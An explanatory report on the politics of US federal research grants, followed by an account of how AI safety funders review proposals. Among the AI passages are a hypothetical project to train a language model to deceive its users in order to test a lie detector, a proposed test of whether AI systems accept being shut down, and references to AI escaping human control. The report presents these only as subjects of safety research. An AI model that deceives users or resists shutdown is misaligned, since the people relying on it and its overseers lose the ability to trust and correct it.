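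Under Section 3, every agency head must name a senior appointee to run a review of both calls for proposals and awards. Before the agency makes an award, the appointee or a designee must discuss the applications with the review panel or the program office. Until an agency had set up this process, it could not publish new calls without the appointee's approval.

Under Section 4, appointees must use their own judgment when choosing grants, and awards must advance the president's policy priorities where these apply. Grants may not promote racial preferences, the denial that humans have two sexes, illegal immigration, or "anti-American values". Other parts of the section could help an unknown engineer with a good idea. Appointees should spread grants beyond the usual winners, value rigor over a university's prestige, and fund some work with the potential for long-term breakthroughs. Between otherwise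 equal applicants, they should prefer the institution that charges less for overhead.

The same section lets agencies keep using peer review, provided that its recommendations stay advisory and are not "routinely deferred to". Reviewers' advice was never binding at either agency, so only the ban on routine deference is new. An appointee who examined 100 recommended proposals and found them all sound would still have a reason to reject a few, because approving all 100 could look like routine deference.

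Sections 5 and 6 make grants easier to end. They direct the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, to require every discretionary grant to allow "termination for convenience". This government contracting term means an agency can stop paying even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. Agencies must also add such terms to existing grants where the law allows, and require recipients to explain each withdrawal in writing.

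A small risk of termination adds up over a long project. If a grant had a 5% chance each year of ending for political reasons, the chance of it stopping early would be 14% over three years and 23% over five. Scientists might reasonably respond by choosing work that produces results quickly, which would undercut the section on long-term breakthroughs. It would also weaken the case for the longer awards that the NSF now encourages.

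Appointees also have little time for each decision. Spending half an hour on each of the NSF's roughly 8,300 yearly awards would take one person 4,150 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Appointees can delegate, but a designee in a hurry will probably judge grants by their titles, their abstracts or a list of keywords.

### The rule proposed in May 2026

An order like this binds federal officials, but the next president can quickly revoke it. On May 29, 2026, OMB proposed a rule that would put much of the order into regulations. Forty-one other agencies joined the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would rewrite rules that cover more than $1 trillion in federal assistance, including about $150 billion for research and development (Marcum and Haddad, *The Public Rejects OMB's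 Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, 2026).

These rules currently bind grant recipients only after the funding agency adopts them in its own regulations. Under the proposal, they would bind recipients directly, and later changes would take effect across the government on a single date. This would move authority from the agencies to OMB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). Senate Democrats argued in a July 1 letter that OMB has no legal power to do this.

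Under the proposal, senior appointees would have to review every discretionary award after the agency selected it and before it issued the grant, to check that the award advanced the president's priorities and the national interest. The proposal also repeats that peer review is advisory, and adds that publishing a call does not oblige an agency to award any grants (Mondaq's *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026)). An agency could therefore fund nobody even if an applicant met every criterion in the call and every reviewer supported the application.

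At the NIH and NSF, agency officials decide which grants to fund. Peer reviewers there have never had the final word, although Walsh (2026) writes in *K-12 Community Urges Trump Administration to Rethink Grant Rule Changes* that independent reviewers currently do. The administration's rule change would add a political official who can overrule both the reviewers and the career staff who know the field.

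The other large change would be termination for convenience, which would let an agency end a grant when this was in its interest, "to the extent permitted by law". The new terms would apply to new awards and to new installments of existing ones, according to Holland & Knight's *OMB Rule Proposes Significant Changes To Federal Financial Assistance Requirements* (2026). A researcher in the second year of a five-year project could therefore come under them with her next payment. The rule would also tighten limits on foreign collaboration and conference travel.

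### Congress's temporary bar

OMB wanted the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026. In June, House Republicans rejected two attempts by Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, to block it. But on August 3 the Senate passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until December 11, with a clause against the rule. Reason's *Senators Want To Claw Back Trump's Spending Power* (2026) reported that Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, said the rule would "politicize grants" and harm biomedical research.

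The House approved the stopgap funding bill by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day. Section 157 of the law (BDO, *More Than a Funding Extension*, 2026) blocks any rule "arising out of" OMB's May grantmaking proposal, or any substantially similar rule (Zhang, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, 2026). The large majority is weak evidence of opposition to the rule, because a no vote was also a vote against keeping the government open.

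Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar at Rutgers University, told Zhang that OMB staff could probably keep working on the final text while the bar lasts. Russell Vought, OMB's director, has since named January 1 as the earliest date to carry out the rule. Agencies usually publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect, so a January 1 start would mean publishing in early December, while the bar is still in force. If OMB waited until December 12 to publish and allowed the full 30 days, the rule would take effect on January 11.

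Other agencies had proposed similar changes. The Education Department and the NSF moved ahead with theirs on August 24, according to The EDU Ledger's *Education Department, NSF Move Forward With Changes to Federal Grant Rules* (2026). More than 100 organizations, including the Association of American Universities, complained in a letter to Congress that these proposals contradicted the stopgap law. They added that NASA and the departments of agriculture, energy and housing had tried to write parts of the OMB rule into their grant policies, Inside Higher Ed reported.

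It is unclear whether the bar covers these agencies. A rule that the NSF writes under its own procedure may not "arise out of" OMB's proposal, though it could still be substantially similar to it. Knott reported that the NSF dropped its matching provisions after receiving more than 3,200 comments on its draft rules, which makes the question less urgent there.

AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that, as of November 23, the bar on OMB still depended on the stopgap law. If Congress does not renew the clause by December 11, OMB will be free to finish the rule. It is also unclear who would carry out the rule at the NSF, because the acting head leaves at the end of the year and Jim O'Neill's nomination as director has stalled in a Senate committee. Any vote on him will probably take place in the next Senate, which Democrats will control.

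### How many people commented

Published counts of the comments on OMB's rule run from about 49,000 to 500,000. The true total is a little over 164,000.

Most of the high counts come from a flaw in the government's comment website. Anyone who attached a file could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on an unrelated proposal, and the proposal's count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). On September 4, the site's managers removed the question about how many people a file represented. Walsh's figure of about 500,000 and the "almost half a million" in Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) both predate the fix.

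The low counts include only comments that officials had already posted online. Greenberg Traurig counted nearly 49,000 on July 8, and Reason gave 62,123 in early August. By September OMB said it had reviewed almost 165,000, which closely matches Marcum and Haddad's corrected total. Their July article had mentioned more than 200,000 unposted comments on top of 51,000 posted ones. The unposted comments alone would exceed the corrected total, so the flaw had probably inflated that figure too.

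Marcum and Haddad used a language model to classify the 51,000 posted comments and found that 94% opposed the rule and 6% favored it. About 16% were form letters. The sample covers less than a third of all the comments, and most people who comment on grant regulations have something to lose from them, so the 94% is weak evidence of public opinion. But OMB has to answer the objections, and a court may ask whether it did.

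### Extra approval and screened words at the NIH

The bar on OMB's rule leaves the 2025 order in force, and agencies were already carrying it out. The NIH has added an approval stage for grants that have passed peer review. This stage delayed awards by 44 days in 2025 and was still delaying them by 42 days in July 2026, so confusion over a new procedure can't explain the delay.

A six-week delay matters little to a scientist planning a new project, but a laboratory waiting for a renewal can lose its staff. If they cost $30,000 a month, the university has to find about $41,000 to cover the delay or lay people off.

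Delaying a grant can also amount to refusing it if the funding expires first. Shortly before the fiscal year ended on September 30, the NSF was more than a billion dollars behind its usual pace of awards, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Political review may have contributed, but staff losses and the shutdown could also have slowed the agency.

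Officials have also screened grants for particular words, and a lawsuit now challenges the use of a list of 235 terms. A list that long will catch many grants by accident. If each term had a 0.5% chance of appearing innocently in an ordinary application, and the terms appeared independently, about 69% of applications would contain at least one. In practice the terms often appear together, so the real share would be lower. Someone still has to read each flagged application to see, for example, whether "bias" refers to racism or to a faulty sensor. Some scientists will censor themselves to avoid that scrutiny.

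In September 2026 the White House considered a draft executive order that would have let a committee of political appointees veto NIH grants. The committee would have included Vought and the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya. Since Bhattacharya already runs the agency, the main change would have been to give Vought, the president's budget director, a say over individual medical studies. Collins wrote to both men on September 22 that the plan would undermine the NIH's review of scientific merit. By the next day reporters were hearing that the White House had backed away from the plan, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. The White House could revive the draft, since the stopgap law restricts rules but does not mention executive orders.

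### Terminations at the NSF

Ending a grant early is more disruptive than refusing one, because the scientist has already hired people and begun the work. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* described how the NSF had chosen some of the grants it ended in 2025. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, had obtained the agency's messages through a public records request.

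Many of the messages concern Zachary Terrell, who worked at the NSF with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. In April 2025 an NSF official wrote that "our DOGE rep" had picked out 500 awards. By then the agency had ended 406 awards and was reviewing another 782. Karen Marrongelle, then the NSF's chief operating officer, noted after a quick look that one of Terrell's lists contained many awards from programs that Congress required the agency to run.

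People outside NSF suggested some of the grants for termination. On May 19 Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated". Later that month he forwarded a list of diversity grants that had come from an adviser to Florida's governor, and asked colleagues to cancel any that were still active. The agency had already ended 10 of the 12 NSF grants on that list.

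Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House committee in July 2026 that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at the NSF. A White House spokesperson said the records don't contradict him because he was speaking only for his own office. That is hard to reconcile with his statement, which referred to the White House as a whole. He could more plausibly say he meant new proposals, not terminations, but terminating a project also takes away its funding.

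The NSF blacked out the White House list, so outsiders cannot check how many of the listed grants the agency canceled or who in the White House wrote the list. The records do show that officials with no part in the original review proposed individual grants for termination. The messages that FedScoop describes contain no scientific assessment of the projects.

### What the courts have decided

Judges have often found the terminations unlawful, but scientists have had more trouble getting the money back. In June 2025, William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the NIH had ended hundreds of grants illegally. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the NIH keep withholding about $783 million during the appeal, because claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears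 financial claims against the government. The Court left in place, by a separate 5–4 vote, Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the terminations.

A scientist can therefore get a policy struck down in one court and still need a second lawsuit to recover the money. The grant legally belongs to her university, so the university may have to bring that lawsuit. It may not want to sue an administration that controls the rest of its federal funding.

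Universities have responded differently. Harvard sued over a freeze of more than $2 billion and won in September 2025. Columbia agreed to pay $200 million and change its hiring and admissions practices to recover $400 million, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. At the University of California, Los Angeles, faculty groups themselves sued, and a judge restored hundreds of NSF and NIH grants. Eos cautions that appeals could undo these victories. Even if the rulings stand, they can't recover the time lost while experiments were stopped or trained technicians found other jobs.

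If OMB's rule takes effect, these cases will be harder to win. Young objected partly to the NIH's poor reasons for ending grants. An agency with a right to terminate for convenience could argue that it hardly needs a reason.

### The argument over political review

The administration's strongest argument is about accountability, since taxpayers can vote out a president whose appointees waste money but not the peer reviewers in a study section. According to National Law Review's *Federal Grants Overhauled* (2026), OMB contends that weak oversight let programs drift from the purposes Congress had authorized, and it lists past awards it considers wasteful.

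A list of bad grants is weak evidence about the thousands of others. The order also gives a broader figure, that more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 went to diversity and other "far-left initiatives". Republican Senate staff produced that estimate by searching grants for key words, a method that also counts studies that mention women or minorities in passing.

The complaint that reviewers are insular is better supported. NIH panels show some favoritism, several funders put novel work at a disadvantage, and reviewers disagree too much about good proposals for their rankings to deserve much weight. ARPA-E's program directors often overrule reviewers, and this has not clearly harmed short-term results.

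But those directors are technical experts with a technical goal, and the order doesn't require a senior appointee to have either. An appointee who distrusts climate research will mark down every climate proposal, and because this is a consistent bias and not random noise, more good reviews won't average it out. In Li's study, reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their favoritism, so an overseer who removes the influence of both may leave the NIH with worse research.

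Much of the critics' case concerns Congress. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown University, said the administration can't add its own conditions to deny money to people who meet the ones Congress set (Talking Points Memo's *Congress May Actually Try to Put a (Temporary) Limit*). If he is right, the accountability argument also counts against the rule, because Congress is elected too and created the programs.

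Other critics fear that nobody could check the decisions. The American Educational Research Association and 19 other groups told OMB that the rule would let agencies end awards "without notice, explanation, or appeal", Walsh reported. In *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, published in *Scientific American*, Dan Vergano (2026) warned that the review of new grants would become opaque. These objections weaken the administration's main argument, since voters can hold an appointee responsible only for refusals they know about. Australians could judge Birmingham's vetoes only after a senator had made them public.

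### Priorities and individual awards

Few critics deny that elected officials may choose research topics. *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the current administration has moved money toward its own interests, including vaccine injuries, harms from 5G networks, and alleged links between gender dysphoria and violence. Many scientists think these subjects are a poor use of money. Even so, a government may fund research on contested questions, provided that qualified teams can compete for the grants and publish whatever they find. If officials pick a team because they expect an answer they will like, they are deciding who gets a grant and calling it priority-setting.

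A large enough change in funding priorities can do more damage than vetoes of individual grants. *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that the NSF plans to phase out its social science office, which funds 64% of American research in those fields. Researchers sued in November 2026 to stop it. The plan would take funding from far more sociologists than Australian ministers ever turned down, without any official having to reject them individually. The lawsuit is partly about whether the president or Congress gets to choose, because the president's agencies can set priorities only within the laws that Congress passes.

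Timing and wording are the best guides to whether officials are setting a priority or choosing which applicants win. A priority should be public before the deadline and specific enough for an applicant to tell whether her project fits. "Research on batteries that cost less than $250 per kilowatt-hour" is specific enough, but an applicant can't know what "awards that do not promote anti-American values" covers until an appointee has read her proposal.

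Governments sometimes have good reason to stop a single award, for example if an applicant has hidden ties to a foreign army. The Australian law allows this on narrow grounds and requires a report to parliament. An American version could require the appointee to sign a written reason for each refusal or termination, send it to the applicant and publish it after removing anything confidential. The president's appointees could still veto dangerous or fraudulent projects, and voters and judges would have a record of how they used that power.

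## How AI safety research proposals are reviewed

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make those systems do what people intend. Some of the work assumes that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers can't count on agreement that their subject is worth studying, whereas most climate and gender researchers agree that theirs is, even when politicians attack it.

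The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity that funds AI safety research, cites a statement that calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Its signatories include the heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited AI researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. More than 100 experts produced the second international AI safety report for a summit in India in early 2026. They described AI's development and risks as highly uncertain, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

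Suppose a researcher wants to train a small language model to deceive its users and then test whether a new lie detector can catch it. Her proposal is high-risk because the detector may not work. It is contested because some experts doubt that AI systems will ever deceive people in a way that matters. It may also be slightly hazardous, since someone could copy her method to build a deceptive system.

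### Reviewers inside and outside the field

A reviewer who works on AI safety may know that someone has already tried a similar detector and that it stopped working on larger models. A computer scientist from another field could easily miss this, particularly if the earlier result appeared in a blog post rather than a journal.

The best evidence for choosing reviewers who know the subject comes from medicine. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, only reviewers who knew a subject closely predicted well how funded projects would turn out. Applying this finding to AI safety is an inference. The field is younger than most of medicine, so its experts have had fewer chances to learn which kinds of project work.

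Supporters of insider review can also argue that a funder settles the premise when it chooses its priorities. A foundation set up to prevent AI catastrophes doesn't need each reviewer to decide again whether catastrophes are possible. A simple formula shows when a reviewer's view of the premise matters:

expected value = chance the premise is right × chance the project succeeds × value if both are true

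The table applies it to three invented proposals. The believer thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will become dangerous in the way the first two proposals assume, and the skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance. The third proposal would be useful either way.

| Proposal | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Believer's estimate | Skeptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 20% | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
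| Test of whether AI systems accept being shut down | 50% | 20 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Fewer errors in hospital software | 60% | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Both reviewers rank the lie detector proposal above the shutdown test proposal, because each reviewer's view of the premise multiplies both estimates by the same number. They disagree only about the hospital software, which the skeptic ranks first and the believer ranks last. A skeptic can therefore help choose among alignment proposals, as long as the same skeptic reads all of them. If the skeptic reads only the lie detector proposal and the believer reads only the shutdown test proposal, the shutdown test will score higher, even though both reviewers consider it the weaker of the two.

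The calculation is less reassuring when proposals rest on different premises. Someone may take AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously but consider deceptive AI far-fetched, and AI safety researchers themselves disagree about which dangers are real.

Outside reviewers are most useful when reviewers from within a field share a mistake. If everyone in the field overrates a fashionable method, adding more insiders won't correct the score. People in a small field may also have taught, employed or funded each other. A grantmaking team of mostly former researchers may appreciate a clever research plan more than a plan to get a law passed.

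Many proposals need both kinds of reviewer. The UK government's AI Security Institute has funded a project, led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, that uses the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. An economist can check the mathematics but may not know whether real AI systems behave as the model assumes, while an alignment researcher may know that but be unable to follow the proofs.

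A funder could ask outside reviewers to judge the method as if the premise were right, and to judge the premise separately. Reviewers may find it hard to keep the two judgments apart. In the simulated biomedical review described earlier, people who read about a weak method also rated the research as less significant. A skeptic might do the reverse and find extra faults in the method of a project that seems pointless.

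### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems and funds research on their risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, charities and AI companies. The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and announced 60 grants in February 2026.

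The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out the process:

1. An applicant submits a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget.
2. Staff check that the applicant is eligible. The institute's Research Sponsors, who are experts in the area, then judge the idea.
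3. Each shortlisted applicant spends three or four weeks with a Research Sponsor, who suggests improvements to the methods, scope and budget.
4. A panel that does not include the sponsors assesses the full application and makes a recommendation. A selection board then decides.

In announcing the results, the institute referred to the final reviewers as expert reviewers and a moderation board.

The UK AI Security Institute judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. To be actionable, research should have tangible outputs and a route to practical use. In *How to apply*, the institute also asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators.

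An application has to pass all five criteria. If a typical proposal had an 80% chance of passing each one independently, it would have about a 33% chance of passing all five. ARIA, one of the fund's partners, expects good proposals in its own programs to be weak in places. An all-or-nothing rule is harder on a proposal that is brilliant in one respect but doubtful in another. The lie detector proposal might fail on feasibility, but the applicant could improve her chances by promising to find out whether the detector works rather than promising a working one.

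The institute's own experts made about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. The panel then approved 59% of the applications they sent it. The institute planned to announce the shortlist on September 17, a week after the deadline. 800 expressions of interest would total about 960,000 words if each were the maximum length, though the sponsors could have started reading when applications opened in July.

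The institute keeps an applicant's sponsor off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This is sensible, because a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. But the panel then has to decide without an explanation from the person best able to say why an odd-looking experiment is worth doing. The panel is also less independent than it looks, because other people from the same group of sponsors chose the shortlist and shaped the proposals on it.

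The published rules don't explain how the panel handles disagreements among reviewers. Each partner in the fund may score applications by its own criteria, so one partner might support a proposal that the others would not. OpenAI, one of the partners, said its money does not influence the selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

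The grant terms are cautious for a fund meant to encourage innovation. The institute recommended projects of four to six months and normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. If a team can't complete a project and has no valid reasons, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A team can complete a project with disappointing results, but if its main idea fails in the second month, it may find it hard to meet the remaining milestones. By contrast, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its investigators five years and permission to change direction.

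There are no results from a 2026 round to report. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications would open in the summer, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to run other academic grant programs, which may work similarly, since an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, also had two stages and used Research Sponsors, according to the institute's *Grants*.

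### Staff judgment at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is a large American philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In its 2025 call for AI safety research, it accepted the disputed premise that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process", so an applicant does not have to persuade a reviewer who thinks this is impossible.

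Applicants to that call first sent a short expression of interest, and staff invited some of them to write a full proposal. Coefficient Giving's program staff investigate possible grants, consult outside experts when they think it useful, and recommend grants to more senior colleagues. ARPA-E's program directors work in a similar way. Reviewers' scores aren't averaged, so a hostile reviewer can't lower the lie detector's average, and one employee who believes in the project can make the case for it.

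The organization has long described its approach as "hits-based giving". It accepts that many of its grants, perhaps most, will fail, because a few great successes could make up for the rest. But ten AI safety grants that all assume future systems will be built like today's language models could all become irrelevant at once if that assumption is wrong.

When staff choose the grants, one person's blind spot can also affect a whole portfolio. ARPA-E's directors at least had measurable goals, such as the price of a battery. A program officer who funds research to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen gets much less feedback on whether those grants were good choices.

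### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends giving away. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 86% of the fund's 2025 recommendations went to AI. Most of the fund's grants give an organization general support instead of paying for a particular project, so reviewers judge the people and their plans more than a detailed experiment.

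An applicant usually needs a quick grant from one Speculator before getting a full evaluation. Speculators are people whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts to approve these grants. A quick grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main evaluation, although an evaluator can occasionally add someone who lacks one. According to the fund, over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant. This figure excludes most applicants who didn't receive one, because they were never evaluated.

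The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve main evaluators, called recommenders, in 2025. Six were in a main group, and three each were in groups concerned with fairness and freedom. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a quick grant. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how their opinions are combined. Each recommender estimates how valuable an additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the estimate can fall as the applicant receives more. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

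A simplified example shows how one advocate can carry a grant. Suppose three recommenders each control $100,000, and four projects each want $100,000. The recommenders rate the value of a dollar to each project:

| Project | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Project X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Project Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Project Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

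A funder that ranked the projects by average score would fund X, Y and Z. If each recommender instead spends a share of the money, Ann funds the lie detector and Ben funds X. Carla then funds Y, because X is already fully funded. Project Z, which everyone liked a little, gets nothing.

Now suppose Ann values the detector's first $60,000, which would pay for a basic test, at 10 and the rest at 3. She would give $60,000 to the detector and her remaining $40,000 to Z, which she values at 4. If Tallinn trusted Ann less and let her direct only $30,000, the detector would get $30,000. One enthusiast is enough to win a grant, but the size of the grant depends on how much the funder trusts that person.

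For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its freedom and fairness groups to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom group recommended $13.99 million and the fairness group $1.8 million, although both had three members. Tallinn's valuations of the recommenders probably explain part of the gap, and the fund's matching pledges may explain another part. These pledges pay out only if an organization raises money elsewhere, and they improved an applicant's evaluation.

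The fund also created an artificial recommender that averaged everyone else's valuations, but it accounted for only about 10% of the $34.33 million total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, got nothing from the artificial recommender. It still received a recommendation of $1.6 million overall, nearly all from the freedom group. Most of the $1.6 million depended on finding matching donations.

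The fund says its system favors applicants who excite at least one recommender. The system works like a more flexible golden ticket, since a recommender can back several projects and vary the amounts. Wang's study of rejected conference papers found that a single enthusiastic reviewer's score did little to predict citations. The fund's recommenders have more reason to be careful than conference reviewers do, because money they give to one organization is no longer available for another. But nobody has tested whether this makes a single recommender's enthusiasm more reliable.

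### Scores at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) uses a more traditional method. Its team previously made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that also supports AI safety. One fund manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers may then read the application and assessment and add their own scores. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, an application succeeds if its average score passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers then check approved applications for legal problems, such as breaches of charity law, and almost all pass.

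The fund may no longer work exactly this way. The description comes from a copy of its website stored in February 2026, and the word "likely" suggests that it was written before the fund had settled the rule. In February 2025 the fund had not yet made any grants, according to ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*. By May 2026 the fund said it was supporting projects and preparing to announce them, according to a copy of its home page on Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

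Under this rule, one manager's strong support usually isn't enough to get a proposal funded. If one manager gives the lie detector a 5 and two others give it a 1, the average is 2.3 and it fails. Two scores of 5 and one of −2 average 2.7, which passes if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 3. The ARM Fund says it is willing to fund projects that will probably fail, provided success would be valuable enough. Its managers can follow that policy only if most of them agree on which of these projects are worth funding, or if an enthusiastic manager persuades the others.

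The other managers read the first manager's assessment before they score, which gives the first manager a good opportunity to persuade them. Sharing the assessment saves time, but it may bring the scores closer together without making them more reliable. This is an inference from the simulated NIH panels, where discussion had this effect.

A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, an online discussion of a 2026 round that let people review applicants in public, had a similar worry that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favor familiar names. The commenter suggested collecting everyone's views privately before the discussion and comparing them with their views afterward. The ARM Fund could do this with little extra work by asking a second manager to score some applications before reading the first assessment.

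### An academic panel at the NSF

The National Science Foundation tried a more conventional approach with its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which opened in 2023 with partial funding from Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals covered the safety of systems that learn from data, including those in ordinary use, so an engineer who wanted to make driverless cars more reliable could apply without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

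A broad call like this lets the NSF's program officers pick reviewers from many fields, though they exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. A panel of computer scientists and control engineers would be good at spotting a weak experiment, but it might also prefer safety problems that can be measured today to speculative work on future systems. The lie detector would probably do better if its author described it as a way to catch false answers from current chatbots. That would be a milder version of how scientists disguise their work to avoid political trouble.

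The program's call had deadlines in 2023 and early 2024, and the NSF does not appear to have renewed it. This leaves the agency with no regular competition dedicated to AI safety whose choices could be compared with those of private funders. The loss matters partly because the NSF sends rejected applicants their reviews, while the UK AI Security Institute gives them no individual feedback, though it lets them revise and resubmit. Applicants who reapply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund will probably face different recommenders, so they may be rejected for different reasons the second time.

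### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The Alignment Project's most visible tie to a grantee is through Yoshua Bengio. He sits on the fund's expert advisory board, according to Computer Weekly, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the fund's 60 grants, to develop what it calls Scientist AI. Board membership doesn't mean he helped select the grants, and LawZero may well have earned its award. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onward. It could settle the matter by publishing who took part in each decision and who stepped aside.

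In at least one earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on how to treat them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't fund that applicant.

A rule against funding one's own employer can't remove weaker ties. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both in the fund's main group of recommenders in 2025. Only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million came from that group, which is consistent with such a rule. But the three people in the freedom group who supplied the rest were assessing an organization run by two colleagues from the same round, and the fund doesn't limit recommenders' conversations outside the formal process. None of this shows favoritism, and recommenders who know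 the field well but have no such ties may be hard to find.

Outsiders can at least see this tie because Bourgon and Soares agreed to be named. Three of the 12 recommenders stayed anonymous, which may protect them from angry applicants but also prevents anyone outside the fund from checking their connections.

Coefficient Giving has said that it does not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual echo chambers. That is reasonable, because the people who understand a new field best tend to know each other. Li's NIH study offers only limited support for this approach, because a reviewer who has cited an applicant has a much weaker tie than a friend or former employer.

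The ARM Fund's description of its process includes no rule on conflicts of interest. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund once drafted a policy for ties that their parent organization's rules didn't cover, but the draft isn't evidence of what they do in practice.

### Screening for harmful side effects

Of these funders, the ARM Fund is the most explicit about harm. It tries to reject grants with a high enough chance of a large negative effect. Its named concerns are research that speeds up AI progress, leaving less time to make the technology safe, and "safety-washing", in which research makes a dangerous system look safer than it is.

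A negative score gives one worried manager some power to stop a grant, but that power shrinks as more people score. If four managers give the lie detector a 4 and a fifth gives it a −5 because criminals could copy the deceptive model, the average is 2.2 and the proposal fails. With nine 4s and the same −5, the average is 3.1 and the proposal passes, although the danger is the same. Deciding on hazards separately would avoid this. The new national review of dangerous virus research works that way, but it covers only the life sciences.

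The UK AI Security Institute mentions "potential risks and mitigation strategies" under feasibility, alongside technical and logistical problems. A reviewer could therefore consider only risks to the project and overlook harm the project might cause. The institute is a government security body and may check for such harm in other ways, but its published criteria don't separately require reviewers to do so.

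At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disown it. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and the fund still recommended $667,000. Other donors can see the objections and take warning, but the objections don't block the grant. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the grants, can make the final adjustment himself, so his judgment is the strongest check on a harmful grant.

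The Survival and Flourishing Fund also requires grantees, by default, to release their intellectual property openly. This helps other researchers check and reuse safety methods, but it could also spread the code for a deceptive model to people the researcher wouldn't have shared it with. The fund allows exceptions, for instance for anti-tampering devices that might work less well if everyone knew their design, and there would be a good case for exempting the lie detector too.

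Reviewers who disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous will disagree about what counts as a hazard. A reviewer who fears advanced AI may reject a project because it could make AI systems more capable, while a skeptic may score it higher for the same reason. Adding outside reviewers could therefore improve the review of a project's methods but weaken the screening for this harm. A funder can reduce the problem by writing down which side effects it wants to avoid, so that reviewers only have to judge how likely they are.

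### Whether the funders choose well

No published evaluation appears to compare the applicants these funders accepted with those they rejected. The UK AI Security Institute requires a final report from each grantee and checks whether the project delivered what it promised. These checks can reveal that a funded project was weak, but they can't show whether the institute rejected stronger ones, because only grantees file reports.

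Funders also cite their successes. The ARM Fund says that its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical, and that the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people. It considers this one of its better grants. The grant shows that the team was willing to back an unusual idea, but a funder that makes many grants will have some successes even if it chooses badly.

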